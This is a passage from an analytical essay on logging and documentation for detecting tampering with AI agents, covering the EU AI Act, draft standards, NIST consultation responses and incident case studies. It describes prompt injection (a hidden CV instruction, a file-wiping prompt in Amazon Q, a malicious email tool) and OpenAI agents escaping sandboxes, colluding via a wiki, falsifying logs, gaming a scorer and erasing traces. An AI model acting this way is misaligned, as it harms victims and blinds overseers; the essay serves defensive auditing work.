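| 11 | The provider writes technical documentation before the system goes on sale and keeps it up to date | It includes versions, data provenance and later changes, but needs no hashes |
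| 12 | The provider builds the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime | For most systems there is no list of fields |
| 15 | The provider makes the system robust and secure, including, where appropriate, measures to prevent and detect poisoning of data or models | It prescribes no particular test |
| 19 | The provider keeps the logs under its control for at least six months | Data protection law may require a shorter period |
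| 26 | The deployer does the same with the logs under its control | As for Article 19 |

Article 12 requires logs to help identify risks and substantial modifications, and to support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. A modification is "substantial" if the provider's original assessment of the system did not foresee it and it affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. The reference to these modifications is the closest Article 12 comes to addressing tampering. It lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. These include the time of each use and the people who verified a match.

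Zhao objects that Article 12 requires recording but doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, or who should write them. For example, an agent might rank job applications, which is a high-risk use. An applicant hides an instruction in white text in a CV, and the agent ranks that CV first. A log of the time, the candidate's number and the rank is an automatic record of events, but an investigator would need the text that the agent read to find the attack. If the employer claims that a person reviews every rejection, somebody also has to decide whether a click recorded by the harness is enough evidence of that review.

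This vagueness is understandable, because Article 12 also applies to recruitment, exam grading and safety components in lifts, and a single list of log fields would suit none of them very well. But it also lets a provider comply with the article while making claims that an auditor can neither confirm nor refute.

Article 14 creates a similar difficulty for human oversight. It requires that overseers be able to understand a system's limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Zhao points out that a log of confirmations is not evidence that overseers understood the limitations or stayed aware of the bias.

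#### When the duties apply, and to which agents

An amendment adopted on 8 July 2026 postponed these duties. As Zhao reports, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as lifts. Before the relevant date, an operator who keeps no logs doesn't breach the articles in the table.

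Many agents will remain outside these duties even after those dates, because the classification depends on the use or the product, not on how capable the agent is. An agent that answers suppliers' queries and emails reports for an accounts department has no listed use, and neither do most coding assistants. If a manager asked the accounts agent to shortlist job applicants, the duties could apply even if its model and tools stayed the same. The Act also exempts some systems within the listed areas, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task and don't profile people.

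Separate rules require developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on those models. The documentation helps an operator describe the model, but it won't show what an agent did on a particular day.

Where the high-risk duties apply, the authorities can obtain the provider's logs by making a reasoned request. None of the articles in the table gives the same right to a customer or to somebody whose data the agent sent to a stranger.

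Australia's rules for its own government agencies come closer to naming the useful fields. *Statement 4*, part of the government's technical standard for AI, requires agencies to provide end-to-end auditability. Suggested measures include logging every modification to the system's operation, with the person who made it, the authority for it, the reason and the system version. An examiner who finds a mismatched hash needs a history of authorised changes, and this log would come close to providing one. But these measures are only suggestions, and the same list allows an agency to switch off the recording of inputs and outputs.

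### Standards that could name the fields

Technical standards could supply the detail that Article 12 leaves out. According to Zhao, the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, reached a final draft in August 2026, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval in late September. The European standard may matter more for the Act because once the European Commission formally cites such a standard, a provider who follows it is presumed to have met the duties it covers.

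The logs required by AIMS, the draft on agent identity, are meant to let an investigator reconstruct what an agent did and what it was authorised to do. AIMS requires tamper-evident records with at least seven fields, but leaves the policy model and compliance criteria to each deployment, so an operator still has to write down what the agent may do. The draft is unfinished and creates no legal duty.

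OWASP, a nonprofit organisation for software security, published a list of the ten main risks of agentic applications in December 2025. In the entry on tool misuse, OWASP asks operators to log the arguments that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient of an email. Logging these arguments would fill the main gap in the AIMS fields.

Even a company that followed both documents could miss an email that the harness never logged. Zhao therefore wants standards to require every deployment to name a second writer of records for each class of consequential action and routinely compare the two records. That would be a considerable change, since none of the sixteen agent frameworks Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting its writer.

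### Where respondents to NIST agree and differ

NIST's consultation on agent security closed on 9 March 2026. Its questions covered attacks on agents, backdoors and misaligned behaviour, but not the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks, so the responses are more relevant to tampering than to misuse.

*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), written for the Technology Policy Institute, a US think tank, summarises more than 80 substantive responses. The most common position was that NIST should extend its existing security frameworks instead of building a new one. *Assessing Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence* (Mackoul, 2026), written for the Computing Community Consortium, puts more emphasis on what is new and describes agent security as in many ways fundamentally different from earlier cybersecurity. The two views are compatible, and Riggs and colleagues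 found wide support for both.

Respondents also broadly agreed that monitoring is necessary and still immature. Partnership on AI, the monitoring company Splunk and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology all described logging standards as underdeveloped. A separate NIST report (2026) on monitoring AI after deployment found repeated calls for more guidance. But respondents differed in how much they would require of the records.

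Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) ask for the most documentation. Their paper for the Center for a New American Security, *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, calls for comprehensive, unalterable records of actions, reasoning, tool calls and data flows, because an agent may act differently each time it runs and an investigator can't count on repeating a run to find out what happened.

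Anthropic (2026) also recommends audit logs, but says the amount of protection should depend on what an agent can access. A coding assistant confined to a sandbox needs less than an agent that can change a company's live systems. This is a sensible way to limit costs, but the operator has to keep reassessing the risk, because one new credential can turn a low-risk agent into a high-risk one. Anthropic considers the harness the natural place to keep logs because every action passes through it. This is convenient, but an operator who follows this advice still needs an independent record elsewhere.

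The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry-supported body for developers of advanced AI, warns of backdoors planted through poisoned data. It recommends research and guidance in five areas, including tool access and agent evaluation, but logging is not one of them. This omission is odd because a log of someone using a well-hidden backdoor may be the first evidence that it exists.

Civil-society responses were broader in scope. The Future of Life Institute's *NIST RFI Response* draws on an analysis of real incidents and includes legal and institutional ways to keep people in control.

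#### Incidents without an intruder

Anthropic identifies a gap in the definition of an incident. US federal guidance treats a cybersecurity incident as an event that occurs "without lawful authority" and endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data. Anthropic describes one agent without access to email that passes on a message by editing a calendar invitation, and another that works out employees' salaries from budgets and offer letters it was allowed to read. The user didn't intend either result, but nobody broke in and the agents used valid permissions. Microsoft made a similar point, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam.

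The definition affects which records are kept. If a company's incident procedure starts only when it finds unauthorised access, the calendar log may expire before anyone preserves it. An investigator can't know at the start whether the cause was a planted instruction or the agent's own choice, so the procedure has to cover both.

#### Voluntary or compulsory disclosure

Trade associations asked for voluntary, flexible guidance, but Staufer and colleagues think their Index suggests that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that structured requirements may be necessary. Their evidence shows that companies publish little when they are free to choose, but not which requirements would work.

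Wallsten and Oh Lam think the difference between voluntary and mandatory standards may be smaller in practice. Courts could use a voluntary NIST standard to judge whether a company had been negligent, and government buyers and insurers could require it. They also warn that a standard built around one company's design could shut out competitors. This is a reason for a logging standard to specify the fields and the independence of the log writer, but leave the choice of software open.

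When several companies build an agent, no single one can vouch for all of it. Hayum and colleagues explain that the developer of a closed model can sign each response to confirm the model's identity and version, but can't confirm the system prompt, tools or harness that another company added. A company that runs the entire platform can confirm more, and for an open model, the cloud provider can sign for what ran on its machines. A disclosure rule aimed only at model developers would therefore miss most of the parts of an agent that someone can tamper with.

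### The case against wider disclosure

Privacy is probably the strongest objection to keeping detailed records. A full log of the accounts department's agent would contain customers' names, bank details and private correspondence, so a thief could get them by stealing the log instead of attacking the agent. NIST asked respondents about legal and privacy obstacles to monitoring, and Hayum and colleagues describe commercial ones. To win business customers, some AI providers promise to store no inputs or outputs. This protects customers from a leak at the provider, but it also removes a copy of the messages that the operator couldn't have edited.

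Hayum and colleagues propose a compromise in which providers would voluntarily keep metadata and data about the agent's behaviour for a minimum period, such as 30 days, with access limited to people dealing with incidents and risks. This would preserve signs such as a sudden rise in requests, but it would be much less useful against a slow attack. In the accounts example, somebody uploaded the fake policy document a month before the agent sent the customer list, so the record of the upload might already be gone. Metadata might also show that the agent used its email tool but not who received the email. The AI Act's six months would be long enough for this case, provided that the log contained the right fields.

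Companies also worry about trade secrets. A system prompt may contain months of work, and training data can reveal a developer's methods. This is a good reason not to publish them, but a poor reason to keep no record of them or refuse every outside examiner. A published hash of the prompt gives competitors almost nothing to copy, and supervised access of the kind Casper and colleagues describe can protect the weights and the data.

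Some disclosures could help attackers. NIST asked which ones might create new vulnerabilities if they became compulsory or public. Clear examples would be a list of the events that a monitor ignores, since an intruder could hide among them, and the secret prompts that an examiner uses to test whether a provider has swapped its model. Staufer and colleagues considered the risk that their own work might direct attackers to weakly protected agents, and included only information that was already public. An operator can publish how long it keeps its logs and who writes them without publishing its alarm rules.

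Different people can therefore receive different records. One possible division looks like this:

| Recipient | What they receive | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Stated policies, types of record and their writers, hashes of approved components | Whether a claim is specific enough to audit, and whether a component later changes |
| The customer | Logs of its own runs, versions of tools, notices of changes | What the agent did for that customer |
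| An auditor or authority | The full reference description, selected raw logs, supervised access to the model | Whether the records agree and the stated policies hold |

Tiered access requires the public to trust the auditor, and it fails if the auditor receives only records the operator picked. The auditor should choose the sample and be able to compare it with a log from another source, such as the mail gateway.

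Redaction can reduce the risk within each tier. For example, the operator can replace each email address with its own fixed code and mark whether the address is inside or outside the company. An auditor could then see that the agent sent forty reports to a single outside address without learning whose it was. If the operator used a new code for each entry or blacked out the addresses, the auditor couldn't see that pattern.

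An outsider could guess the address behind an ordinary hash as easily as a short prompt, so the codes should come from a keyed hash, which also takes a secret key as input. The operator can let an independent party hold the key and reveal individual addresses when investigators need them. The full text of longer content, such as attachments, still has to be stored somewhere, because nobody can recover a hidden instruction from a hash.

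Storing complete records of an agent's runs can cost less than expected. Suppose an agent makes 20 model calls per run, with 400 kilobytes of text in each, and completes 1,000 runs a day. Its records would grow by 8 gigabytes a day and reach about 1.5 terabytes after six months, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. Securing the records, answering requests for access and paying people to investigate alarms cost more than storage.

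Those expenses are a greater burden for small companies. ACT, an association of app developers, was the only respondent to raise this directly, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam. It warned NIST that guidance designed for companies with enormous computing resources could exclude small developers. A small operator could keep full records only for actions with serious effects, such as payments and external emails, and use the bank's or mail provider's existing logs as the second record. The operator would then have less evidence of what the agent had read, so it might discover a theft but be unable to find the document that caused it.

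## Is documentation a prerequisite? The argument and the incidents

Records cost money and put customers' data at risk, so an operator who could detect tampering without them would have good reason to keep fewer. The argument that nobody can do so has four premises:

1. Tampering is a departure from an authorised state.
2. To recognise a departure, an examiner needs a statement of the authorised state.
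3. The examiner also needs an observation of the actual state.
4. That observation has to be outside the tamperer's control.

An examiner therefore needs both the statement and a trustworthy observation to detect tampering. If "documentation" means these two things together, it is a prerequisite for detection.

The argument is valid, but its premises would have to be true of every kind of detection. Noticing that something is wrong takes far less evidence than showing that no change occurred, and most of the counterexamples are cases of someone noticing a problem.

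### Testing the premises

Tampering is, almost by definition, a departure from an authorised state, but this leaves open whose authority counts. Suppose a tool's developer publishes a new version that steals data. The developer was entitled to publish and authorise that version, but it departs from what the operator approved, which is what matters to the operator. If the operator installs every update automatically, this departure is harder to establish, because the operator has arguably approved whatever the supplier sends.

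The weakest premise is that detecting tampering requires a statement of the authorised state. A customer who discovers that a stranger has their bank details knows that something is wrong without having read any description of the agent. A defender of the argument could reply that the customer's expectation is itself a statement of the authorised state. But that makes the premise trivial, because an operator with no documents would then have "documentation" as long as somebody expected something.

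Anomaly detection is a better counterexample. A program learns from past activity what is normal and raises an alarm when something differs, so it produces its own reference. But that reference records what happened, whether or not anyone approved it. Like the baselines used in black-box tests, it can therefore include earlier tampering, and a legitimate update can set off an alarm. Without a statement of the authorised state, an examiner can detect a change but usually can't tell whether it is tampering.

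Detecting tampering requires an observation, because without one the examiner would be guessing. However, the examiner doesn't need to observe the altered part itself. If a changed prompt makes an agent reply strangely, users can see the effect without seeing the prompt. People can also notice a problem without recording what they saw, although an investigator who arrives a month later will need a record.

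Always requiring an observation outside the tamperer's control is too strict. Tamperers make mistakes, and they can't always get back every copy of what they wrote. If an agent's own log lists an email to a stranger, that is evidence against the agent, unless somebody invented the entry to frame it. A log with no such email is very weak evidence that none was sent, as the proof about the unlogged email c established. An examiner therefore needs an outside observation to show that nothing happened, but not to find a lead.

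A developer who tampers with their own product also writes the reference description, approves the changes and publishes the hashes, so all of these will match the altered version. This doesn't refute the argument, because the examiner still needs a statement of the authorised state, but that statement has to come from somebody else.

| What the examiner has | Notice a problem | Find the altered part | Establish who did it | Show that nothing changed |
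|---|---|---|---|---|
| A victim's complaint | Yes, once there is visible harm | Rarely | No | No |
| A learned baseline | Yes, if the change affects what it measures | Sometimes | No | No |
| Documents from a developer who tampered | Only if the developer slipped up | Only if the developer slipped up | No | No |

None of the three lets an examiner show that nothing changed. The argument succeeds for that purpose because all four premises hold, but it doesn't apply to noticing a problem. Real cases show how much an examiner can do between noticing a problem and showing that nothing changed.

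### Grok's system prompt, May 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. It is less of an agent than the other systems discussed here, but its system prompt serves the same purpose as theirs. According to a company statement reproduced by VentureBeat, somebody changed this prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. The new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget reported the result under the title *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

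Grok replies in public, so anyone could see that its replies were strange without knowing the approved prompt. But the replies didn't show whether the cause was the prompt, the model or something Grok had read. Only xAI could determine that, and it published its explanation within two days. Somebody had bypassed the company's review process for prompt changes, but Neowin notes that xAI didn't disclose who. Grok also questioned the Holocaust's death toll, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the same change was responsible, which outsiders couldn't determine themselves.

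A similar incident had occurred in February, when Grok was instructed to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineering lead blamed an employee for the instruction. According to *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*, the company reversed the change as soon as users began pointing it out.

The operator could have detected the May change much sooner, without waiting for offensive replies, by comparing a hash of the running prompt with a stored hash of the approved one. A program making that comparison every minute would have raised an alarm by about 3:16, provided that whoever bypassed the review couldn't also replace the stored hash.

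xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing source code, so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised stricter checks on employees and a round-the-clock team to deal with incidents that its automated systems miss. The published prompts give outsiders a statement of the authorised state, which they previously lacked. They still have no observation of the actual state, because nobody reading GitHub can see which prompt is running on X. An employee who changed only the running copy would leave the published one untouched. Outsiders would again have to notice odd replies, though this time they could point out that the published prompt doesn't explain them.

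### Amazon's coding agent, July 2025

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant that programmers install as an extension to the Visual Studio Code editor. In July 2025, an outsider inserted an instruction for the assistant into the extension's public source code. The instruction was to delete the user's files and cloud resources, according to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025). Amazon then shipped the altered code in official release 1.84.0. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports more than 964,000 installs since the extension's launch, a figure that covers all versions.

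The outsider submitted the change on 13 July, and the release followed on 17 July. *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (2025) says that Amazon knew nothing about the change until security researchers reported a problem on 23 July, six days after the release. Amazon published a clean version the next day. But AWSInsider describes an Amazon bulletin dated 19 July that already mentions the attempt. If that date is right, Amazon may have known something two days after the release.

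Amazon's cloud business, AWS, found that a syntax error had kept the malicious code from running. With no victims to report the attack and no change in the assistant's behaviour to detect, someone had to inspect the code to find it.

Comparing the code with Amazon's own release wouldn't have revealed the tampering, because the release itself had been altered. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) gives the SHA-256 hash of version 1.84.0 so that people can identify the bad version. A week earlier, a user who checked an installed copy against the same hash would have concluded it was genuine.

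A list of the changes Amazon had approved since the previous version could have exposed the change before release. Provided the intruder couldn't edit the list, a program could have compared it with the differences between the two versions and found one change that nobody had approved. AWS traced the problem to an access token with overly broad permissions, which let the intruder write to the repository itself.

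The timeline is public partly because GitHub Archive, a record kept by neither Amazon nor the intruder, stores public activity on GitHub. CyberInsider reports that security researcher Michael Bargury used it to reconstruct the events and found an account name. Someone also told the news site 404 Media that they were responsible and had wanted to expose "AI security theater". The account name and the claim make it fairly clear how the events are connected, but they don't establish who the person was.

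### An email tool that made copies, September 2025

Postmark sends emails on behalf of companies. A tool called postmark-mcp, published on the software registry npm, let AI agents send emails through Postmark. From version 1.0.16, the tool also sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the tool, which used its name without permission.

The security company Koi's scanner flagged version 1.0.16 because the tool behaved differently from earlier versions, and its researchers then found the single added line. Detection without a written description can't go much better than this, since comparing the new version with earlier ones revealed both the change and its location. A person still had to decide that the line was a theft and not, for example, a badly designed archiving feature.

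Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* dates the first version to 15 September 2025, the altered one to 17 September at the latest, and the public reports to 25 September, so discovery took around eight days. Koi says the tool worked perfectly for fifteen versions and became part of developers' daily routine, but on Snyk's dates those versions all appeared within about two days, which left little time for a routine to form. Koi's damage estimate also deserves caution, because Koi calls its assumptions guesses and sells the kind of scanner that made the discovery. The estimate assumes that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads led to active use, giving 300 organisations, and that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day.

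The agent's log would not have revealed the hidden copy, even if the harness had accurately recorded every call and result. The tool's code, which Snyk published, shows that the tool's log line and its reply to the agent both include only the intended recipient. The email service's records are the place to look, and both Snyk and Postmark told users to check their email logs. A program that compared the recipients in the agent's log with those in the delivery records could have found the extra recipient after the first email.

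Storing a hash of the approved version would have worked even earlier. If an operator had approved version 1.0.15 and their harness had refused to run anything with a different hash, they would never have sent an email through the altered tool.

### When the developer is the tamperer

The person who published the harmless versions of postmark-mcp also published the harmful one, version 1.0.16, so all the documentation that came with the tool was his. A signature from his key would have been valid, and if he had kept a change log, he could have described the harmful version as a routine improvement.

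According to the files that Snyk reproduces, the release he numbered 1.0.18 on npm was labelled 1.0.14 in one file and 1.0.0 in another. This was probably carelessness, but it would have confused an operator who identified tools by their reported version instead of by a hash.

When Koi contacted the developer, he didn't reply but removed the package from npm. The removal didn't delete the copies already running on users' machines. Koi and Snyk could still show what the tool had done because they had its code, but an operator who had relied on the registry to keep old versions would have had none to compare.

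The operator therefore needs its own statement of how the tool should behave, which can be short. For example, the operator can write a rule that emails go only to the recipients the agent names without knowing the tool's code. The delivery records would have shown that the tool broke this rule, whatever the developer wrote about it.

This is much harder with a hosted service, because the customer never has the software. The developer holds the approved version, the running version and the history of changes. In the Grok case, the public has only xAI's word that the change was unauthorised. No public evidence contradicts this, but xAI holds the records that could confirm it, such as the history of the review system.

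Publishing the approved prompt in advance limits what a dishonest developer can do. Once outsiders have dated copies, the developer can't later claim to have approved a different prompt. It could still run a different one, and outsiders would need attestation or supervised access to find out.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

In the remaining cases, nobody had tampered with the agents. OpenAI's agents ran as OpenAI had set them up, but they broke the rules about what they were permitted to do, which is misaligned behaviour in the terms used here. A check of their weights, prompts and tools against a reference description would have found no mismatch.

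The most serious of these incidents was the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well models can find and use security flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another and from the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI's technical report gives most of these dates:

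| Date in 2026 | What somebody observed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent use an improvised message board, and saw forbidden internet access | The leaders who later handled the response didn't know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run | The staff on call advised that the run needn't stop |
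| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that somebody had gained administrator access to an internal server | OpenAI took the server offline and resumed its security tests on 7 July |
| 13–16 July | Hugging Face detected an intrusion and announced it on 16 July | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Another alert led OpenAI to unexpected behaviour in an ExploitGym run | OpenAI investigated, but saw no link to Hugging Face yet |
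| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | The companies compared notes and recognised that they were probably investigating the same incident |

#### What the victim could establish

Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days without any description of OpenAI's agents. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that language models sorted its security signals and that the connection between several of them revealed the attack. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the company later reported that several layers of its defences had produced signals, but that nobody had connected them during the attack. Both accounts can be true if the company connected the signals late.

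*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the later report, which reconstructs about 17,600 actions over five days. These are only the actions that Hugging Face could recover by matching its own platform logs with some of the agents' logs, which it had retrieved from an outside server the agents had used. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell what share of the total this was.

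An investigator with perfect records can evidently still lack a tool to analyze them. Help Net Security calculated that a person reading one action a minute would need twelve days without sleep. Hugging Face therefore used language models for the analysis, but the safety filters in commercial models blocked the attack data because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company had to use an open-weight model on its own machines.

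Hugging Face also recognised that the attacker was a system of AI agents, but on 16 July it didn't know which model was behind it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes Hugging Face's initial account as the victim's view and says OpenAI supplied the part that Hugging Face couldn't.

OpenAI couldn't do it alone either. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. The credentials worked like an unplanned correlation identifier because they appeared in both companies' records.

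OpenAI had relevant observations almost eight weeks before it made this connection. It had also defined what was authorised clearly enough, since the agents weren't supposed to have internet access. It lacked a rule to stop the run when such access occurred and refer it to someone who could judge it. More documentation would have made little difference without that rule. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

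#### What the internal records added

Hugging Face believed that the agents had wanted to steal the test's solutions. Outside investigators reached a different conclusion from the agents' reasoning, which only OpenAI had. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway.

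The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. To estimate what was missing, they drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered just over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board. This is a good way to measure completeness, although OpenAI supplied both sets of records.

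In over 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had falsified some entries. This counts as tampering because the definition includes the records about an agent. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. They saw no agent succeed in deleting or editing entries afterwards, but couldn't rule it out, because agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the messages by the time OpenAI collected them on 20 July. The investigators also acknowledge that very successful tampering might leave no trace in a transcript. They think it unlikely that this happened, because they would have expected to see some attempts of intermediate quality as well.

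Other limits came from the format of the records and the terms of access. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. The investigators could request data but not fetch it themselves. OpenAI agreed to the questions in advance, could remove non-public information from the report, and vouched that the transcripts were complete as supplied. The investigators say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

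They also had to leave most of the transcript reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it didn't make clear that an agent had been plainly deceptive. They found no sign that it lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

### Posts on a public wiki

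A second group of agents left its records where anyone could find them. From May 2026, they posted thousands of pages on an old German-language wiki that hardly anybody still edited. Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* reports that the wiki's administrator was the first to notice the pages and took them for spam. At the peak, the agents created about 400 pages a day and the administrator deleted about 100. The administrator could see the harm but had no way of knowing what was behind it.

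Four outside researchers found the posts in late August because they were looking for agents that had gone outside their permitted environments, according to Eastern Eye's *What happens when AI agents learn to hide from humans*. They published their study, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, on 4 September, 103 days after the first successful post on the wiki. They counted about 18,000 posts, in which agents shared answers to timed research questions and ways around their restrictions.

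The researchers attributed the agents to OpenAI from several kinds of evidence:

- Many of the agents chose names such as "OpenAIResearcher".
- 98.5 per cent of about 17,000 edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses.
- Requests from OpenAI's own tool for reading web pages usually followed within minutes of an edit.
- The agents used more than 3,700 names over six weeks, which would have been expensive for an outsider to arrange.

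Each of these is weak evidence by itself, since anyone can choose a name and Microsoft rents its servers to many companies. Together they are fairly convincing, because the agents wrote the names but the website recorded the network addresses. Some of the evidence would also fit an outside customer running OpenAI's models on Microsoft's servers. The researchers thought this less likely, partly because of the scale and partly because OpenAI's safeguards for customers would probably have blocked some of what the agents tried.

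The website's logs also suggest that OpenAI found out around 21 June. Visitors from addresses registered to the company began to view the pages that day, and the agents stopped posting almost entirely after 22 June. Eastern Eye cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known about the episode for weeks before the study appeared. According to Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026), the company said that it hadn't seen the study in advance and couldn't respond meaningfully.

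*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists three kinds of information that help investigators explain an incident: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the agent's tools. The wiki researchers had only partial activity logs. The sites didn't save very short edits, so collusion.wiki describes some deleted pages as unrecoverable. The researchers couldn't tell whether the agents were being trained or tested, and they had no access to the agents' reasoning, which might have explained the agents' motives.

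OpenAI was in a much better position to notice the agents' posts early than the administrator of a nearly abandoned wiki, who was the first to deal with them. The researchers believe that the agents were allowed to read the internet but not to write to it. If so, OpenAI could have found the first successful post, on 24 May, by checking a record of what the agents sent to outside sites against that rule.

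### Australian government websites

A 1 October 2026 report shows how little outsiders can establish about intent. The cybersecurity firm Asymmetric Security analysed OpenAI agents that had gained unauthorised access to government websites. According to The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says*, the activity targeted Australian government sites and other public bodies between March and September. It seems to have begun with harmless tasks, such as collecting Australian health statistics.

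The firm found that the agents had tried to erase traces of what they did, but couldn't determine whether this was a deliberate cover-up. An agent that cleans up after every task could leave the same gaps in the record as one that is hiding something. OpenAI has the instructions the agents received and the reasoning they wrote at the time, which might help distinguish the two cases. Even this evidence might not be conclusive, since a model's written reasoning can be incomplete.

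OpenAI said that most of the activity it had reviewed so far was routine research, and that its models often turn to government sites as authoritative sources. This is compatible with the firm's findings, because a few break-ins could easily be hidden among many ordinary visits. OpenAI had also acknowledged in August that its models sometimes tried, without success, to erase or change their own logs in internal tests. That makes a deliberate cover-up more plausible, but it isn't evidence about what happened in Australia.

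Even without knowing an agent's motives, a website's owner can use the site's access logs to establish that it got in, if the logs still exist. An owner who kept each entry for six months would have deleted the last entries from March by the day the report came out.
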